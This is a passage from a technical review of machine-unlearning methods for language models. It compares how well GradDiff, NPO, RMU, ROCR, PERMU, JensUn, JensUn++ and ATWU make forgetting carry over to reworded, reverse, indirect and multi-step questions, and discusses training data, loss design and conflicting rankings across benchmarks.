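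These results seem to conflict with those for syntactic diversification, possibly because the datasets differ. TOFU's name questions all have nearly the same form, while LPF's questions about dates, names and places are worded in many different ways. Paraphrasing may help most when the original questions share a rigid pattern. In experiments on invented families and authors, Wu and colleagues also found that unlearning with three wordings instead of one helped gradient ascent only slightly.

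### Adding reverse questions and nearby retained facts

Peleg and colleagues changed the type of question as well as its wording. They used the same methods to unlearn the Challenger disaster, training once on the narrow dataset and once on SUITE. The narrow set already had 15 variants of each direct question, so on the forget side SUITE mainly adds reverse questions. The two forget sets are similar in size (400 and 450 items). The table gives the worst-case forget rate after training on each.

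| Method | Direct or indirect, narrow → SUITE | Reverse, narrow → SUITE | Any question, narrow → SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 12% → 4% | 8% → 0% | 16% → 4% |
| NPO | 28% → 12% | 92% → 0% | 96% → 12% |
| PDU | 24% → 20% | 92% → 24% | 92% → 36% |
| RMU | 80% → 68% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
| JensUn | 0% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 12% → 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 4% → 0% |

NPO and PDU improved mostly on reverse questions, which SUITE includes in training. This shows that a developer can suppress answers to a form of question by training on that form, even when the test words the questions differently.

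The indirect questions are a better test of generalization, because neither dataset uses them for training. The number of facts that only indirect questions revealed fell from three to one for NPO, three to none for GradDiff, three to two for PDU, and 19 to 15 for RMU. Training on reverse questions may therefore help with indirect ones too, but the counts fell by only one to four of the 25 facts. The comparison does not include multiple-choice questions, where Ye and colleagues found some of the weakest forgetting.

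SUITE also adds to the retain set other facts about the shuttle, questions with the same sentence patterns, questions that share the word "Challenger", and general knowledge. During training, Peleg and colleagues pair each retained question with a forget question of the same form, such as two fill-in-the-blank items, so that the form alone doesn't show which answer to suppress. When they trained JensUn++ without this pairing, its score on retained questions fell from 50.5% to 48%.

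The gains therefore can't be credited to the forget set alone. Peleg and colleagues also removed the same-pattern, shared-word and general-knowledge questions from the retain set, one group at a time. JensUn++ still forgot every fact, and its retained average fell by at most two points. Its score on shared-word questions rose from 62% to 68% when training left those questions out. But JensUn++ had forgotten nearly everything after the narrow training too, so this result does little to explain why NPO and PDU improved. Training NPO on SUITE's retain set with only direct forget questions would be more informative.

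The training settings also differed, because Peleg and colleagues tuned them separately for each dataset. GradDiff's learning rate was ten times lower on SUITE, which probably explains part of its better retention. PDU allows a closer comparison, since one of its SUITE runs used the same learning rate and loss weights as the narrow run. From the narrow run to that SUITE run, the rate over all questions fell from 92% to 20%, and the retained average rose from 40% to 44%. But the model's replies to ordinary requests got much worse. Their score against the original model's replies fell from 39% to 22%, where 50% means equal quality.

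NPO's retained average did not improve on SUITE. Keeping it at about 40% required tripling the weight on the retain loss; with the original weight and a similar learning rate, it was 33%.

After either kind of training with RMU, the model revealed each fact in response to at least one question. A tenfold higher learning rate on SUITE reduced the share of facts revealed to 76%, but the model's MMLU score dropped from 58% to 24%, about what guessing would achieve.

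### Variety against quantity

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal and colleagues (2025) report that unlearning on WMDP and MUSE can work about as well with as little as 5% of the forget set as with all of it, even when that 5% is chosen at random. They call this the coreset effect and attribute it largely to a small number of keywords that recur throughout the texts.

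Variety may still help. Texts on one hazardous subject share much of their vocabulary, so a few may be enough to suppress the whole subject. Twenty-five separate facts about the Challenger have less in common, and a small sample would leave most of them out. A method that reacts to keywords can also do well on a benchmark but fail when a user describes the subject without those keywords, as RMU did with the indirect questions.

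Xu and colleagues also compared the effects of size and variety, using RMU with five different forget sets to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured variety using the distances between vectors representing the texts' meanings. The test had four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

| Forget set | Size in chunks of 128 tokens | Diversity | Accuracy after unlearning |
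|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMDP texts | 1,000 | 0.17 | 26% |
| BiForget | 9,403 | 0.32 | 29% |
| Textbook-style texts | 20,893 | 0.16 | 27% |
| Texts from a keyword-based method | 20,000 | 0.20 | 38% |
| Filtered texts | 92,737 | 0.27 | 47% |

The model scored 47% before unlearning, so the largest set had almost no effect, while the smallest worked best. Diversity did not predict forgetting either. The official texts were also the closest to the subject, but closeness doesn't explain the whole ranking, because the textbook-style texts worked far better than the filtered ones despite being further from the subject. The unlearning method matters too, since OBLIVIATE brought accuracy down to 32% with the filtered texts.

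On biology, BiForget did slightly better than the official texts with less than half as much material. RMU lowered accuracy from 71% to 27% with BiForget's texts and to 28% with the official ones. Xu and colleagues attribute BiForget's weaker result on cybersecurity to the target model, which had learned less about that subject and so generated less suitable texts.

### Computing costs and errors in generated questions

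Generating BiForget's Harry Potter set took about five hours on one H100 graphics processor. A few paraphrases of a single fact would take far less time, because that set covers a whole subject. Adding more wordings needn't make training longer, since the number of passes can be reduced, as Singh and colleagues showed. Testing also takes time. For one SUITE topic, training took about an hour and a half and evaluation another 45 minutes.

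Using an outside model to write paraphrases can also expose private facts to another company. Developers could avoid this by running a smaller model locally. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, paraphrases by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model prevented relearning nearly as well as those by GPT-4o.

A faulty paraphrase can do harm because training treats it as a correct forget question. If a generator turned a question about the Challenger's last flight into one about its first, the model would be trained to forget a fact it should keep. Xu and colleagues warn that their generated texts can change the original meaning, and the filter for syntactic diversification also let through an imprecise question about Takashi Nakamura, an invented author. The recorded answer gives his full birth date, but the question asks only about "a future literary voice" who emerged in Tokyo in 1952. That description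 also fits real writers, and a model that gets Ryu Murakami's birthplace wrong could apply it to him. Training against the answer could therefore affect questions that have nothing to do with Nakamura.

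## Which training objectives generalize best

More varied forget and retain data helped some methods far more than others, so the training objective also matters. Objectives differ in what they change, which affects which questions are likely to still elicit the forgotten information.

| What the method changes | Methods | Questions likely to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of the recorded text | Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO | Questions whose answers use other words |
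| The reply | Refusal training, DPO, JensUn, JensUn++ | Questions that don't trigger the refusal |
| The internal representation of the subject | RMU, ROCR | Questions that leave out the subject's name |
| The whole distribution over next tokens | PERMU | Questions that use the fact as one step of an inference |

The categories overlap. JensUn, for example, also matches the whole output distribution on retained questions.

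### Redirecting a name to another person

Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), a method from Ye and colleagues, changes how the model recognizes the subject. It can make a model process "Stephen King" as if the prompt had contained "Donald Trump" instead.

ROCR edits one early layer. Part of each layer turns the incoming vector into an activation $k$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Earlier research suggests that this is where a model adds facts about a subject, at the last token of the name. ROCR changes only $W$, in three steps:

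1. It runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the activations at the end of the name, which gives $k_f$.
2. It averages the layer's internal vectors for each name. The difference $R = h_{\mathrm{Trump}} - h_{\mathrm{King}}$ is what the layer has to add to turn one person into the other.
3. It changes $W$ so that the output for $k_f$ moves by about $R$, while the output for ordinary text stays the same.

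Activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries stand in for ordinary text. A matrix $P$ removes every direction that these activations use. The published solution then simplifies to

$$\Delta W = \frac{R\,k_f^\top P}{1+a}, \qquad a = k_f^\top P\,k_f$$

This is a rank-one matrix, a column times a row. It moves the output for King's name by $\frac{a}{1+a}R$, which is 90% of the way to Trump if $a = 9$. The edit took 21 seconds and needed no training, whereas DPO took up to 40 minutes.

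The table shows results on ORT, the benchmark with four question formats. In each cell, the first number is the percentage fall in the probability of answers the model should forget, and the second is the fall for answers it should keep. A minus sign means the probability rose.

| Model | Plain question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 71 / 3 | 60 / 8 | 24.5 / 3 | 29 / 2 |
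| Mistral | 59 / 7 | 45 / 6 | 19 / 2 | 22 / −3 |

On Llama 3, ROCR suppressed the target facts more in every format than gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training or DPO did. The clearest improvement was with Mistral on multiple-choice questions, where ROCR lowered scores on the target facts by 17 points more than scores on the retained ones, compared with less than three points for each of the four older methods.

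On Llama 3, however, ROCR's effect depended on question format about as much as gradient ascent's did. With both methods, scores fell 41% as much on multiple choice as on fill-in-the-blank items. The model's ability to rule out wrong options could explain this gap, but not the one for spelled-out answers, where the effect was 40% as large as on plain questions for ROCR and 34% as large for gradient ascent.

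ORT also has no questions that refer to King without naming him. Since ROCR reacts to the activation at the end of the name, a question about "the author of *The Shining*" might bypass ROCR, as indirect questions bypassed RMU.

### What happens to harmless facts about the same person

After Stephen King was redirected to Donald Trump, the model gave "The Art of the Deal" as King's first novel and said his family settled in Queens when he was 11. When Ye and colleagues redirected King to Apple's Tim Cook instead, the model answered the question about the novel by saying that "Stephen Cook" ran Apple and was not a novelist.

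ORT counts these replies as successes because it aims to unlearn everything about King. Its questions for testing retained knowledge cover unrelated topics, so the benchmark doesn't measure what happens to harmless facts about him. Those facts seem unlikely to survive, since the edit responds to his name whether the question is about his illness or his books. If a developer redirected Anna Berg to another architect, the model would probably stop revealing her diagnosis but also credit her with the other architect's buildings.

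Ye and colleagues also tried a variant that redirects the name to a vector chosen to produce a refusal. It beat standard ROCR in some formats, but its effect varied more across formats. A refusal would prevent the false claims about Berg, but the model would still lose its knowledge of her career.

### Learning from a question with a blurred name

Wang and colleagues' method, PERMU, finds out what a model would say if it couldn't recognize the subject of a question. In their example, the question is which sport Lionel Messi plays. After "He plays", the model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.83 and "football" 0.12. When PERMU adds random noise to the input vectors for Messi's name, words such as "the" and "for" become the most likely, and "soccer" falls below 0.01.

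If $p$ is the original distribution and $p'$ the one with noise, the model trains toward

$$p_{\mathrm{target}} = p' - C\,p, \qquad C = 0.1$$

The original version first measures how sensitive the model is to each token and adds noise to the most sensitive 40%. The model turned out to be especially sensitive to names, so a faster version adds noise only to those. This cuts each training step from 156 seconds to 24.

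PERMU should avoid one weakness of gradient ascent. If the subtraction applies to probabilities, as in the published formula, the first step of size $s$ changes each token's logit by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,(p'_i - p_i)$$

If the noise makes "football" very unlikely, PERMU lowers its logit by about $0.12s$. Gradient ascent against the synonym "soccer" would instead raise the logit of "football" by $0.12s$.

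PERMU's measured benefit depends on how much the model has to forget. When the model unlearned 5% of TOFU's invented authors, PERMU lowered the probability of the recorded answers to reworded questions about them to 32%, compared with 53% for the best of 13 existing methods and 12% for the retain-only model. At 10%, PERMU and the best existing method both reached 41%. PERMU also did more damage to answers about the other invented authors. After unlearning 5%, those answers had a probability of 85% with PERMU, compared with at least 94% with the existing methods.

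There is only weak evidence that PERMU suppresses other wordings of the answer. On the trained questions, paraphrased answers had a probability of 9.1% after PERMU and 9.5% after gradient ascent. PERMU also did little to suppress one-step inferences. On ZsRE, the model's answers to questions requiring such inferences still had a word overlap of 86% with the recorded answers, compared with 49% for the retain-only model.

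### Moving gradually toward a refusal

JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about what it should forget. Standard refusal training is similar but often damages other knowledge. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to how the training measures the distance between the model's output and the refusal.

Standard refusal training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the refusal to the model's output. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

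$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose the model gives the next word of the refusal a probability of $q$. Singh and colleagues prove that the total size of the gradient on the logits is

$$G_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2(1-q), \qquad G_{\mathrm{JSD}} = q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At $q = 0.001$, the gradient is about 2.0 for KL training and 0.007 for JensUn. At $q = 0.5$, it is 1.0 for KL training and 0.27 for JensUn. Before unlearning, the model would hardly ever say "No idea", so $q$ is close to 0, where KL training has nearly its largest gradient and JensUn has almost none.

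The difference matters because of the retain loss, which in JensUn is the divergence from the original model's output on retained questions. The model being trained starts out identical to the original, so this loss is zero at first and doesn't limit how the model changes. With KL, the first updates therefore follow the forget loss alone. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, those updates damaged the model's ordinary replies, and later training didn't repair them. With JensUn, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size throughout training.

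The lemma concerns a single token's logits, but results on the LPF questions about historical events agree with it. Training with KL left 1% of the target facts recoverable in the worst case and reduced correct answers to retained questions from 60% to 51%. JensUn left none of the target facts recoverable and reduced correct answers to retained questions only to 56%. On ordinary requests, the JensUn model's replies had a win rate of 48% against the original model's, where 50% means equal quality, compared with 36% for the KL model's.

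JensUn's forgetting also lasted longer. After further training on unrelated text, the KL model revealed 40% of the facts and a GradDiff model 51%, up from 2%, while JensUn's rate rose only to 3%. Training on LPF's retained questions raised JensUn's rate to 23%, but doubling the number of unlearning steps beforehand kept it at 3%.

### Refusing partway through an answer

Models trained with JensUn can still give bad replies. The training target repeats "No idea" to match the length of the original answer, so the model doesn't learn how a natural refusal ends. When asked about Britney Spears, one model started with "No", continued with "doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and then repeated itself.

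In JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues use a more natural refusal, taken from the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist. For Llama, the refusal is "Unfortunately" followed by "I am unable to verify this information". The loss puts half its weight on the first token, because a wrong first token affects everything after it.

JensUn++ also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to answer, which ordinary refusal training leaves out. If the recorded answer is "It broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff", some training examples supply "It broke apart" and continue with the refusal. At every position within the supplied words, the target is the refusal's first token.

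A further change balances the two losses automatically. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the logits, training multiplies the forget loss by

$$\alpha = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. The forget loss therefore can't dominate early on, and the retain loss can't take over once the model has learned to refuse. Training applies this factor only when both losses are above a small threshold, since the retain loss starts at zero.

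The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model after it unlearned SUITE's four topics one after another. Gibberish is measured on replies to forget questions, and the win rate on replies to ordinary requests.

| Method | Worst-case forget rate | Gibberish | Retained questions answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 0.4% | 53% | – |
| GradDiff | 38% | 84% | 47% | 47% |
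| NPO | 29% | 25% | 43% | 38% |
| PDU | 33% | 80% | 52% | 48% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77% | 50% | 38% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0% | 52% | 49% |

After training with JensUn++, the model revealed three of 100 facts, all from the last topic. On a Mistral model, the advantage in forgetting almost disappeared, with 3% of facts revealed after JensUn++ and 4% after JensUn. But the Mistral model trained with JensUn answered 73% of questions about the facts to be forgotten with gibberish, compared with none after JensUn++. JensUn++ therefore improved replies more consistently than it improved forgetting.

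Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics at once on three models. The models revealed up to 10% of the facts after JensUn++ and up to 20% after the next best method.

### Standard objectives on harder questions

In *OFMU*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) compared several standard objectives on paraphrases, questions that take two or three steps, and questions in a second language that ask for an English answer. They used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had unlearned 5% of TOFU. Their own method, OFMU, first raises the forget loss while discouraging similarity between the forget and retain gradients, then restores retained knowledge, and repeats these two steps.

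The table gives their forgetting score, where higher is better. The last column is the model's utility score on the paraphrase test.

| Method | Paraphrase | Multi-step | Second language | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
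| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Every method scored lower on multi-step and second-language questions than on paraphrases. NPO had the largest drop and fell behind SimNPO, but the two differ by only 0.02 on each test, less than the variation between runs. OFMU's lead over SimNPO on multi-step questions is equally small.

The scores don't show how much forgetting carries over, because the table has no results on the trained wording or for the model before unlearning. The paper's main results use TOFU's p-value, on which GradDiff scored almost zero, so GradDiff's 0.35 in this table must be on another scale. The utility scores also conflict. With the same model and amount of forgetting, RMU scores 0.02 in the main results and 0.58 in this table. The order of the methods is therefore weak evidence about which generalizes best.

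In another experiment, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri drew five random forget sets from TOFU. They report that the ranking of objectives could change from one set to another, especially the order of NPO and GradDiff.

### Why the rankings disagree

Each paper that introduced one of these methods ranks its own method first overall. Researchers know best how to tune the method they designed, and they often test it on a benchmark that contains the problem it was meant to solve.

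In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) used an automatic search to tune the settings of every method, including their own, ATWU, which reduced one source of bias. They then tested worst-case paraphrases with a judge model. In the table, forgetting is the percentage fall in the judge's score for target facts, and loss is the percentage fall for retained facts.

| Method | TOFU forgetting | TOFU loss | TOFU win rate | RWKU forgetting | RWKU loss | RWKU win rate |
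|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 40% | 17% | 48% | 82% | 37% | 43% |
| DPO | 60% | 15% | 39% | 12% | 17% | 43% |
| NPO | 48% | 5% | 49% | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| SimNPO | 69% | 7% | 51% | 52% | 30% | 46% |
| RMU | 87% | 1% | 51% | – | – | – |
| JensUn | 98% | 10% | 11% | 85% | 36% | 47% |
| ATWU | 95% | 4% | 58% | 81% | 23% | 46% |

GradDiff produced the least forgetting on TOFU but more than ATWU did on RWKU. DPO did better than NPO on TOFU but far worse on RWKU. The TOFU and RWKU results come from different models and different data, so it is unclear which difference changed the ranking.

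The ranking of RMU and GradDiff also varies between studies. On SUITE, RMU revealed every Challenger fact in the worst case and GradDiff revealed 4%. GradDiff also did better on LPF, in Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's comparison and across languages. But on TOFU, with careful tuning, RMU removed more than twice as much as GradDiff. This may be partly because paraphrases of TOFU questions usually keep the author's name, which RMU reacts to, while SUITE's indirect questions leave the name out. Yüce and colleagues emphasize tuning and report that several older methods performed much better than earlier papers had suggested.

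Small changes to a loss can matter as much as the choice of method. ATWU learns a weight for each token in the forget set, so that training concentrates on the words that carry the fact. It combines these weights with a bounded version of gradient ascent:

$$\ell = p^{\beta}\log p$$

This loss is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.007 for $\beta = 0.2$, so pushing a token's probability below that point does not reduce the loss further.

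In a test on a one-billion-parameter model, Yüce and colleagues replaced the learned weights with correct labels for the tokens that carry facts. The score, forgetting minus loss, was 39.5 with ordinary gradient ascent and 86.2 with the bounded loss. A bounded loss without token selection scored 41.5. Selecting the right tokens helped greatly, but only with a bounded loss.

Some results recur, but the evidence doesn't support a full ranking. Gradient ascent without a retain loss either causes little forgetting or ruins the model. JensUn caused more forgetting than any other method on both of Yüce and colleagues' benchmarks, which supports its designers' results. The quality of replies from models trained with JensUn is much less predictable, with win rates from 11% to 53% across the studies. JensUn++ addresses this weakness, but its scores come from its designers' dataset, and the two JensUn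 papers share several authors.

### Broken replies and confident false answers

A low forget rate can also come from general damage to the model. In Singh and colleagues' main LPF test, the model trained with gradient ascent revealed no target facts, but it couldn't answer any retained questions either. The model trained with GradDiff revealed 2% of the target facts and kept most of the retained knowledge, but its win rate on ordinary requests was only 22%, partly because it repeated single words.

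A model can also produce gibberish only on the forgotten topic. After a Mistral model unlearned SUITE's four topics with GradDiff, it revealed 6% of the facts and answered 94% of the forget questions with gibberish. Its win rate on ordinary requests was still 45%. The facts may be inaccessible, but a user can easily tell that something is wrong with the model.

False answers are harder to notice. A PERMU model generated the answer that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was known for erotica, and when the question was reworded, for mythology. Neither reply contains the recorded answer, French literature, so both count as forgetting. If the author were real, a reader might believe these false claims. Peleg and colleagues consider such answers legally and ethically unacceptable, so they chose a refusal.

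An invented genre isn't necessarily a fault by the retain-only standard, since a model that had never read about Al-Kuwaiti might also guess. But a model that had never heard of Stephen King would have no reason to attribute Donald Trump's book and childhood home to him, as ROCR's answers do.
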